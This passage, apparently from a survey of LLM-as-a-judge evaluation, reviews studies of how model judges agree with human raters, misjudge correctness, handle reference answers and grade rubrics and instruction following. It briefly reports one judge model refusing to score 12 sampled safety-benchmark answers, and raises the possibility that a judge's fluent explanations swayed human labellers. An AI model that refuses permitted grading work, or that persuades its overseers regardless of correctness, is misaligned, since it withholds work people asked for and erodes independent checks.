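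*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a study of business advice, has a larger sample and a more favourable result for the judge. Forty-seven professionals wrote 413 questions based on decisions they had faced at work in Europe. Two experts independently ranked six models' answers to each question, scored them on a general rubric and checked them against a list of points a good answer should cover. Grading one question took about five hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was not among the six models, then did the same grading.

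The paper compares rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. If $p$ is the share of answer pairs that two graders put in the same order, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = 2p - 1$$

Two experts' rankings had a tau of 0.34, which means they ordered about 67% of pairs the same way. The judge and an individual expert had a tau of 0.47, or about 74% of pairs. The judge also agreed with an expert more than two experts agreed with each other on rankings derived from the rubric scores (0.48 compared with 0.35) and the checklists (0.51 compared with 0.43).

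The judge exaggerated the differences between models, giving the strongest, Fable 5, an average rubric score of 4.54 out of 5, compared with 4.14 from the experts, and the weakest, Mistral Large, 2.72, compared with 3.04. Arnal and colleagues dismiss the judge's advantage as an artefact of this exaggeration, but stretching a scale cannot raise Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order. A more likely explanation is that the judge ranked the models in much the same order on every question, while individual experts varied more. Sticking to the usual order is a good way to match a random expert, just as siding with the majority was on MT-Bench.

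The judge and the experts put all six models in the same overall order, so the judge's scores were good enough for readers who only wanted the ranking. However, the scores overstated the gap between Fable 5 and Mistral Large by about two thirds.

Older results on health advice were less encouraging. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 25 questions in its own field. GPT-4, when instructed to act as an expert, agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and the psychologists 64%. Without those instructions, agreement was 64% and 60%, a difference equivalent to one question out of 25 in each field. All three models are now well out of date.

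The table compares human agreement with the judge to agreement among people, where a study measured both in roughly the same way.

| Task | Judge | People with people | Judge with people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, no ties | GPT-4 | 81% | 85% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Office work, half credit for ties | GPT-5-based grader | 71% | 66% | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Code completions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 68% | Mittal and colleagues |
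| Code edits | Skywork Critic | 67% | 56% | Mittal and colleagues |
| Code chat | GPT-5 mini | 70% | 66% | Mittal and colleagues |
| Business advice, order of pairs | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 67% | 74% | Arnal and colleagues |
| Dietetics | GPT-4 as expert | 75% | 68% | Szymanski and colleagues |
| Mental health | GPT-4 as expert | 72% | 64% | Szymanski and colleagues |

The rows can't be used to rank the tasks, because the judges, models and scoring rules all differ. But the judge beat the human baseline only in the two tests that compared six models of widely varying quality. This is probably not a coincidence, because knowing which models are generally better helps a lot in predicting human preferences in such tests.

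Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score answers on safety benchmarks. The judges applied each benchmark's own criterion instead of deciding which of two answers was better overall. On a random sample, the judges agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.82. However, Claude refused to score 12 of the sampled answers.

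### Judges and people find different items hard

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges struggle with the same items as people. If they did, a benchmark builder could find doubtful verdicts by looking for items on which people disagree. The researchers had 17 open-weight models rate 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the facts in the article.

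A raw disagreement could simply mean that one rater is strict, so they used a statistical model to account for such differences first:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{rating} = c+1)}{P(\text{rating} = c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - k_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the strictness of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of scoring well on dimension $d$, and $k_c$ is the difficulty of moving from rating $c$ to the next one up. They fitted the model once to the human ratings and once to the judges' ratings. An item counts as hard for a group if the group's ratings are, on average, far from the model's predictions.

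Human and model judges' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37, but their estimates of hardness had a correlation of only 0.15, or 0.09 by rank. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three human experts and the seven largest model judges, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for hardness.

Noise may explain some of this, because a few ratings give only a rough estimate of an item's difficulty. But the two groups also differed systematically by criterion. If "hard" means above the group's own median difficulty, 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for the judges, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the judges and 57% for people. These judges seem less reliable at checking a summary against its source than at rating its coherence, even though people don't find the checking especially difficult. The largest judge had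 only 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for leading models.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

All of these comparisons treat the human label as the right answer, but many items have no single right answer. Two people can disagree without either being wrong, and one person may find two verdicts reasonable but have to pick one because the form allows only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "rating indeterminacy". It arises when an item lacks context or when the instructions leave a word such as "toxic" or "helpful" open to interpretation.

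Suppose 100 people must say whether a comment is toxic, and 40 say yes. Perhaps 40 are sure it is toxic and 60 are sure it isn't, or perhaps all 100 think either answer is reasonable and 40 happened to choose yes. The votes are identical in both cases, and collecting more votes like these wouldn't help us tell which is true. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, votes show what people consider reasonable only if the form covers every combination of views, for example by including a "maybe" option and telling people to use it when both answers are reasonable.

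Requiring a single answer can make a good judge look bad. If people who could go either way tend to answer "no", while the judge tends to answer "yes", the two will disagree on many items even though both consider the same answers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking both people and judges for every answer they consider reasonable, then comparing those sets. Whoever uses the judge can decide later how to handle the unclear cases. A content moderator, for instance, may want to remove anything that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading.

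They tested this with eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, a toxicity task, the judge that came first under the usual method was 30% worse than the one their method selected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on single answers and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small came first with sets of reasonable answers.

Pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers can also have more than one acceptable verdict, and the tie button only partly solves this problem. A person may choose a tie because two answers are equally good, or because one is better for a beginner and the other for an expert. Someone with the second reason would probably accept any of the three verdicts, but the benchmark records only the tie and marks a judge wrong for picking a winner.

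### Experts, lay users and presentation

Even when human preferences are clear, a judge may match those of the wrong people. Szymanski and colleagues repeated their comparison with ten lay users for each field and found that GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time, well above its agreement with the dietitians and psychologists. When told to act as an expert, it agreed with the lay users slightly less often, 76% of the time. The researchers suggest this pattern arises because companies train models mostly on the preferences of ordinary users, which the models then reproduce as judges. The gap between agreement with lay users and with experts amounts to only four or five questions in each field, but the experts' explanations are consistent with it.

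The experts paid most attention to errors and possible harm. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often didn't mention such problems and repeated details from the answers. GPT-4 also tended to treat detailed answers as clear, whereas the experts wanted short answers that a client could follow. A company could use a judge with 80% agreement on this test to find out which answer its customers will like, but not which answer is safe to give them.

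Experts are still influenced by presentation, though. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall in the professionals' votes for GDPval, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that it stood out for qualities such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, including correct calculations and careful attention to instructions. The professionals weren't wrong to reward layout, which is part of a slide deck's quality, but someone choosing a model by win rate would have passed over the more accurate one.

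### Did GPT-4 correct its labellers or persuade them?

When a judge and a person disagree, the person may have made a mistake and the judge may be right. Zheng and colleagues collected some evidence on this in 2023 by showing labellers GPT-4's explanation when their votes on MT-Bench differed from its own. The labellers found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

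Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people make better judgments. That is plausible, because each labeller had to judge at least 20 two-turn questions and could easily miss an arithmetic error in a long answer, or an instruction the answer didn't follow. It makes sense for labellers to change their vote when they learn of such a mistake.

But the labellers may also have changed their votes because the argument was confident and well written. A labeller who didn't know much economics could easily have accepted GPT-4's mistaken praise in the bond example. We can't tell which happened, because nobody checked independently which verdicts were right. A better test would have shown some labellers an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict. If about a third of them had changed their votes too, the explanations would have been persuasive whether or not they were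 correct.

The gap between the two percentages means that in at least 41% of the disagreements, the labeller thought GPT-4's explanation was reasonable but still wouldn't change their vote. Some labellers may have been polite or stubborn, but we would also expect this result if many of the questions had two defensible verdicts.

Whichever explanation is right, labels that people revise after seeing a judge's reasons are no longer an independent check on that judge. In the MT-Bench votes without ties, GPT-4 and the experts disagreed 15% of the time. If the experts had changed their votes to match GPT-4's in 34% of those cases, agreement would have risen from 85% to about 90% without any improvement in the judge.

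## Judging whether an answer is correct

For questions with a known right answer, researchers can compare a judge's verdicts with the truth instead of with people's preferences. These questions are also harder to judge. Unless the prompt includes the right answer, the judge has to solve the problem itself while reading the solution it is grading.

### How a wrong answer misleads the judge

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described an elementary mathematics question that GPT-4 could solve on its own but misjudged after reading two models' answers. They then tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in both orders, and counted how often it called an incorrect answer correct. With the default judge prompt, this happened in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt told GPT-4 to reason through the problem before grading, the count fell to 6. When the researchers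 had GPT-4 solve the problem separately first and included its solution in the judge prompt, the count fell to 3.

GPT-4 knew enough to avoid most of those 14 failures, because the solution that prevented them was its own work. The answers in the prompt probably steered it wrong. A language model generates each word based on all the text before it, so a confident worked solution makes the same steps, including the wrong one, more likely to appear in the judge's reasoning. That would also explain why reasoning first helped less than a separate solution, since both answers were still in the prompt while GPT-4 reasoned. But the difference between 6 and 3 failures is too small to settle this, and all the trials used the same ten questions.

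Many current models reason before they answer even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so the figure of 14 out of 20 is out of date. But a judge may still be unable to solve the problem, or may be able to solve it and still follow the wrong answer it is grading.

### JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench to test judges on harder questions. They took college-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro, puzzles and competition mathematics from LiveBench, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench, whose answers can all be checked automatically. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept only the questions it got right at least once and wrong at least once, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each. The set has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

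Because one model wrote both answers, a judge gains little by comparing their style. The wrong answers are also easy mistakes to make, at least for GPT-4o, which didn't reliably avoid them. A judge could still have used formatting as a shortcut, because the automatic checkers sometimes rejected a correct answer that was laid out in an unexpected way. So Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check the answers, and dropped any on which the two checks disagreed.

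JudgeBench's comparison of models with random guessing is too harsh. The paper became known for finding that strong models, including GPT-4o, were barely better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt and 57% with one that made it write its own answer first. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie once. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would therefore score 25%. The paper's 50% baseline fits only a judge that guesses once per pair and gives the same answer in both orders.

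This also helps to explain some very low scores. PandaLM, an older model trained specifically for judging, scored 13%, probably because its verdict changed with the order of the answers on most pairs, not because it preferred wrong answers. The same rule gives an advantage to reward models, which score each answer separately and so aren't affected by order. Guessing would earn them 50%. The best reward model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64%, but Claude had to choose the correct answer in both orders.

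Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on JudgeBench with one verdict per pair, so their figures aren't comparable with the original ones. Kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, the same judges all had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each picked the right answer in 96% of JudgeBench pairs, even with most of their built-in reasoning switched off.

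The wider range makes JudgeBench much better at separating good judges from mediocre ones. Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, had kappas of 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench, but 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 for agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, but second from last for judging correctness on JudgeBench.

The claim that judges are near chance on hard questions is out of date for the best models. It was never quite right for GPT-4o either, which picked the right answer 67% of the time in the 2026 runs. Newer models aren't always much better, though, and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, was right only 70% of the time.

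A bigger reservation about the 96% is that the wrong answers in JudgeBench are mistakes GPT-4o made in 2024, and how hard a mistake is to spot depends on which model made it. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude scored 64% on the GPT-4o pairs but only 45% on its own, while GPT-4o's score fell only from 57% to 54% on the second set. A benchmark builder in late 2026 needs a judge that can spot the mistakes of models about as strong as itself, or stronger. High scores on GPT-4o's mistakes don't show that a judge can do this, and newer judges may also have seen the questions in training.

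Claude Opus 4.8 missed three inaccurate explanations in Zhang and Coston's sample, all from a set written by five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Three cases prove little, but mistakes by newer models are the kind that matters now.

### Giving the judge the answer

A reference answer changes the task from solving a problem to comparing two texts, which weaker models can do well. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Three trained annotators had compared each answer with a reference and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.80. By the paper's standard, 23 of the models judged much like another annotator. Four more, led by Mixtral 8x22B with a kappa of 0.81, agreed with the annotators more closely than the annotators typically agreed with each other.

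Mixtral was also the worst of the 21 judges on JudgeBench. Eight models appear in both studies:

| Judge | Kappa with a reference (Han and colleagues) | Kappa on JudgeBench, no reference (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.31 |
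| GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The numbers in the two columns aren't comparable, because the questions and scoring scales differ, but the models' rankings are. The rank correlation is about −0.3. With only eight models, that isn't evidence of a real negative relationship, but it does suggest that how well a model judges without a reference is a poor guide to how well it judges with one. Mixtral wrote some of the answers in the test and may have favoured them, which could have given it an advantage.

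A more recent study, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), used much harder questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark covering many subjects. Ten reasoning models then marked each answer correct or incorrect with the official answer in view. Each model was tested with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, which made 60 versions of the judge. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and lowering the reasoning effort made no difference. This is what one would expect if the judges were comparing answers rather than solving the questions.

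However, the 96.5% is partly circular, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the 60 versions agreed on an item. The judges agreed unanimously on 429 items and nearly so on another 124, so average accuracy could not have been below about 90%, and a mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as a correct verdict. The researchers settled only the other 47 items by hand. The average implies that the judges were right on between 60% and 82% of those.

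The direction of the errors also varied. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Detailed prompts lowered this share by 29 percentage points, and switching the judge model changed it by up to 56 points. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts. If 56% of those errors changed from wrongly accepting an answer to wrongly rejecting one, the score of the model under test would fall by about 4 points. That drop is small compared with the gap between a strong and a weak model, but large enough to matter when two papers use different judges and report scores 3 points apart.

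### Wrong references and strict judges

A judge that follows a reference answer will repeat any mistake in it. If 5 reference answers in 100 are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, while a weaker model that makes the same mistakes gets credit for them. These errors therefore matter most at the top of a leaderboard.

Much of the work in building a reference-based benchmark goes into making sure the reference answers are correct. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer questions about long logs of an AI agent's actions. Annotators with research experience wrote 12 question-answer pairs for each log, 2,496 in total. Every answer had to rest on explicit evidence in the log, and a second annotator reviewed the set. For another part of the benchmark, the researchers built simulated environments whose exact state they knew, so a program could generate the references.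 In most subjects, references can't be generated this way, and some correct references later become wrong, such as an answer about a regulation when the law changes.

Even a correct reference can make a judge too strict. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency about fire-safety rules, and used the agency's official replies as references. GPT-4o both answered the questions and graded the answers. Two of the researchers then checked its verdicts against the official replies and the relevant legal texts, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.88.

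| | People say correct | People say incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge says correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge says incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with the human graders on 88% of answers, and nearly all of its errors were correct answers marked wrong. It rejected 97% of the answers the humans marked wrong (specificity) but accepted only 85% of those they marked correct (sensitivity). As a result, it scored 62% of the answers as correct, compared with 72% for the humans. Any self-preference GPT-4o may have had did not make it grade its own answers generously.

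Chae and colleagues traced the strictness partly to the references. The agency's replies were often short, and GPT-4o tended to reject answers more detailed than the reply. It also rejected some correct answers that were less specific than people would have liked. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it asked for a single verdict on whether an answer was both factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", so a correct answer could be rejected as incomplete. In the rare cases where the judge was too lenient, it tended to accept a general answer that left out a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

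### A judge that was too generous

A judge erred in the other direction in *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which tested a university chatbot that explains how students can postpone an exam. The chatbot runs on a compressed version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, that is cheap to host. Three people scored the correctness of its answers to 43 questions on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 scored the same answers using the same rubric, three graded examples and the policy passages the chatbot had retrieved.

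The average human score was 1.24 and the judge's was 1.44. The judge and the humans gave the same score to only 18 of the 43 answers, and kappa was 0.14. Agreement between pairs of human raters averaged 0.60, so the difficulty of the questions explains only part of the disagreement. The judge agreed more closely with the humans on whether the answers were grounded in the university's documents, with a kappa of 0.40.

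Farinas and colleagues then repeated the exercise with an uncompressed version of the same model on a commercial host. The average human score for correctness rose clearly, to 1.43, and kappa between the judge and the people rose to 0.46. But the judge's average score for this version, over three runs, was 1.48, barely higher than before. A university that relied on the judge would have concluded that the compressed model was about as accurate as the full one.

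With only 43 questions, the exact kappas are imprecise. The two versions also differed in host and retrieval code as well as compression. Still, the comparison failed because the judge graded the worse version more leniently.

Several differences could explain why this judge was lenient and the fire-safety judge strict. GPT-4o, the fire-safety judge, had to accept or reject each answer by comparing it with one official reply. GPT-5.4 could give partial credit, and an answer could look right because it agreed with the retrieved passages, even if it left out something a student needed. Those passages could also be the wrong ones. In a separate check, the retrieval system found no passage containing the answer for 4 of the 36 questions that the university's documents could answer.

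### Checking claims against a source

A judge can't detect many errors without the right document. In one example, a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information, though one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, showed the reply on its own to a judge three times, and it found no error each time. When they added the passages, the judge flagged the reply and cited the price range.

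They measured this on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a source document. Their measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so 0.5 is chance. Without the documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.57 and 0.59. With them, they scored between 0.78 and 0.80. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it did far worse without the documents than Gemini did with them. Even with the documents, the judges got about one claim in five wrong.

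A judge without a source can also be too strict. When Gemini checked sentences from machine-written news summaries without seeing the article, it flagged 93% of the false sentences but also 80% of the true ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the true sentences and caught slightly fewer of the false ones than before, so the article helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

Kumar and colleagues then gave the judge both the article and a good human-written summary, the kind of reference answer many benchmarks already have. This undid most of the benefit, and the judge flagged 70% of the true sentences. The researchers suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long article. A summary leaves out most of an article, so any true sentence missing from the reference looked unsupported. Two repeat runs gave almost the same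 result, but the test covered only one judge and one dataset.

On short factual questions with a single right answer, a reference answer did help. Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.85 when it had the relevant background text and 0.92 when it had the reference answer instead. Adding the reference answer to the background text also helped, by about 0.05. In the fire-safety study, by contrast, the official reply was only one of many correct answers to a legal question, and GPT-4o penalized material that went beyond it. To grade questions like these, the judge needs either the text of the law or a reference that lists what an answer must contain and allows additional material.

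On the same short questions, Gemini, given no evidence, wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and use that as a reference, but the two prompts also differed in wording, so they can't be sure. If they are right, a judge without evidence can err in two opposite ways, by following the answer it reads or by rejecting it for not matching its own guess.

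On summaries of long documents, giving the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.69 to 0.70. A benchmark builder might therefore want to show the judge only part of a long source. In a test on answers with retrieved passages, the judge found 91% of errors when shown only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text. It found 93% with the full source and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Numbering the sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms by about a seventh, and the judge still found almost as many errors.

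### Does a good solver make a good judge?

The evidence is mixed on whether models find it easier to recognize a right answer than to produce one. Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge pairs of answers to them. Each model's overall scores on the two tasks were close, and the models ranked in the same order on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% of the questions and judged 64% of the pairs correctly, compared with 58% and 57% for Llama 3.1 405B, 55% and 57% for GPT-4o, and 40% and 47% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

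The percentages are similar partly by coincidence. A solver needed to be right once, while a judge had to be right in both orders. GPT-4o's solving score was also likely to fall in the middle, because the set contains only questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The models ranked the same on both tasks, which is better evidence that the two skills are correlated, but there were only four models, all from 2024.

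Whether the models were better at solving problems or at judging solutions depended on the subject. All four were better at solving in coding, by at least 14 points, and better at judging in mathematics. GPT-4o solved 74% of the coding problems and judged 60% correctly, while in mathematics it solved 59% and judged 75% correctly. Tan and colleagues conclude that errors in mathematics are easier to spot than errors in code. Another possible reason is that a model writing a program can choose an approach it knows well, while a judge has to follow someone else's approach and find the case where it fails. A judge that can run the code avoids much of this problem.

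A model that can solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it, as GPT-4 did with one problem in 2023. Mixtral's results suggest that a judge given a good reference answer doesn't always need to be able to solve the problem itself. Solving ability matters most when the judge has no reference answer and must grade against its own solution.

Suppose such a judge can solve 80 of 100 questions. Model X gets the same 80 right and ten more, and its ten wrong answers differ from the judge's. Model Y always gives the judge's answer. X is right 90 times and Y 80 times, but a judge that only checked for agreement with its own answers would give X 80 points and Y 100. Real judges can do better, because they sometimes recognize that a solution is better than their own. The risk of inflating Y's score is greatest when Y is the judge model itself or a close relative, which is likely to make many of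 the same mistakes.

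## Judging whether instructions were followed

An answer can be correct and still not be what the user asked for. Suppose someone wants a product description of at most 100 words, in a friendly tone, for first-time buyers, with the word "waterproof" in it. A short program can count the words and search for "waterproof", but a person or a judge model has to read the text to decide whether the tone is friendly and whether a first-time buyer would understand it. An instruction like "Do not give medical advice" also needs interpretation, because there is no sharp line between information about a drug and advice to take it.

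IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, avoids judges by testing only constraints that code can check. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as precise but narrow. Newer benchmarks with a wider range of constraints often have the judge check the countable ones too, and some judges do this badly. In RubricEval, GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 69% of quantity limits and 61% of ordering requirements. For o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, both figures were 89%. The better judges had more trouble with persona. None of the four judges compared was right more than 82% of the time about whether an answer stayed in its assigned role. The labels in this test came from a panel of models, and human annotators agreed with them on 85% of a sample.

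### When the better answer is to a different question

A judge may prefer an answer that ignored the instruction because it sounds better. In ordinary data, the more polished answer usually also follows the instruction, so a judge can get most comparisons right by rewarding polish. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, the first benchmark for testing judges on instruction following, to separate polish from following the instruction. Each of its 419 pairs has one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. Experts agreed 94% of the time on which answer followed it.

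One hundred pairs come from existing preference data, and the other 319 were designed to mislead the judge. For the largest group of these, Zeng and colleagues took an instruction and found a similar but different one in the same dataset. They had a weak model answer the first instruction, then paired its answer with a better-written reply to the second. They threw out pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right and checked the rest by hand.

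With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 94% of the ordinary pairs but only 64% of this largest group of traps. Adding a few general rules to the prompt, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first, raised its accuracy on these traps to 79%. So GPT-4 could often detect that an answer had missed the instruction, but gave this too little weight. ChatGPT did worse than chance on the traps, partly because of how the researchers selected them, but LLaMA-2 and Falcon, which were not used in the selection, did too.

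Yin ran four inexpensive newer models on all 419 pairs in *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026). In English, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 79%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 88% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 91%, with half credit for ties. GPT-4's 2023 results with the plain prompt work out to about 76%, so two of the four were hardly better. The best score leaves little room for improvement, because *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged 4% to 7% of the items in LLMBar's adversarial sets as possibly mislabelled. In some of these items, both answers are reasonable.

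### Finding the constraint that failed

In LLMBar, a judge only has to pick the better answer, but many current benchmarks need a verdict on each constraint. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, collected several answers to each of 842 instructions and had people check most of the answers against every constraint. One answer ranks above another only if it satisfies every constraint the other does and at least one more. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had a Kendall's tau of 0.61 with this ranking, compared with 0.76 for people who hadn't worked on the labels.

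Judges were worse at identifying violated constraints than satisfied ones. Wen and colleagues measured this with F1. For violations, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's "violated" verdicts that were right and the share of real violations it found, so it is low if either share is low. For satisfied constraints, Gemini's F1 was nearly the same as people's (0.91 and 0.92). For violations, Gemini scored 0.68, compared with 0.74 for people and 0.50 for DeepSeek V3.2. Judges did best on numerical and format constraints and fell furthest behind people on style and social situation. Answers from stronger models were harder to judge.

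*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, May 2026), the newest test of this kind, shows how easily a judge's accuracy can mislead. People labelled 653 constraints as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated. For example, one instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e", but the answer includes "A fox hops near a lone tree." The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the right label 85.8% of the time. But 555 of the constraints were satisfied, so a judge that labelled every constraint "satisfied" would score 85.0%. Only three of the 11 judge set-ups beat that, all by less than a percentage point, and one of the three was a Qwen model that may have favoured answers from a closely related model.

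The judges all did better than one that approves everything, which would find no violations and score 0.31 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. They scored between 0.44 and 0.64, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest. They were weakest on partial compliance, which they marked as full compliance more often than as partial.

### From criteria to a total

Rubric grading turns verdicts like these into a score. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) includes an exchange in which a tired parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old and doesn't want a lecture about consulting doctors. The assistant replies that short-term use is generally considered safe, gives a typical dose, and adds that it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks.

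Someone first writes the criteria and gives each a number of points, with negative points for things the answer should avoid. The judge then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. An invented rubric for the melatonin answer might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Judge's verdict | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that short-term use is generally considered safe | 5 | Met | 5 |
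| Gives a suitable dose | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Suggests asking a paediatrician | 7 | Not met | 0 |
| Recommends treatment for this particular child | −4 | Met | −4 |

The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 if not. The answer earns 4 of 15 points, or 27%. If the judge decided that "I'd probably try it" was not a recommendation, the score would double to 53%.

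HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses this kind of scoring. Its grader, GPT-4.1, checks each criterion in a separate request. To test the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether an answer met a criterion in 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the grader's macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.709. A rerun on 3,000 cases in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) gave 0.707.

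That is about as well as the physicians did against each other. They split on 22.5% of cases and marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Given those two figures, one physician's macro-F1 against another would be roughly 0.69. Borgohain and Mariathas also found that physicians were much more likely to disagree when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no more likely when the medicine was uncertain. Clearer test conversations might therefore give the grader a better standard to match.

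The comparison covers only 34 criteria, each shared by many conversations. When *Does the Citation Matter?* applied HealthBench's rubrics to Google's AI Overviews, physicians had written 85% of the 41,180 criteria for individual conversations. The grader may be just as good on those, but the comparison doesn't cover them.

### The same rule in a longer list

Grading each criterion in a separate request is expensive. An answer with 12 criteria, the median in the AI Overviews study, needs 12 requests. Putting the whole list in one prompt reduces this to one request, but Liao and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, found in November 2026 that it can change the verdicts.

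Claude Haiku 5.5 was given the melatonin exchange with a single rule, "Provide information without giving regulated advice". It found a violation and cited the dosing figures and the personal recommendation. Given the same exchange with a list of 57 rules that included this one, it considered the same point, wrote "I don't see major violations here", and concluded that the answer broke none of the rules.

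The 57 rules are a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Six judges ruled on 500 exchanges, both with the full list and with one rule at a time, and repeated each verdict five times. Breaking any rule counts as breaking the list, so the verdict on the list $C$ should match the most severe verdict on any rule $c$ in it:

$$Y_C(s) = \max_{c \in C} Y_c(s)$$

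For an exchange $s$, $Y$ is 1 for a violation, ½ for "unsure" and 0 for no violation. If the two sides differ, the judge is inconsistent. Depending on the judge, this happened on roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges with two randomly chosen rules and 40% to 80% with all 57.

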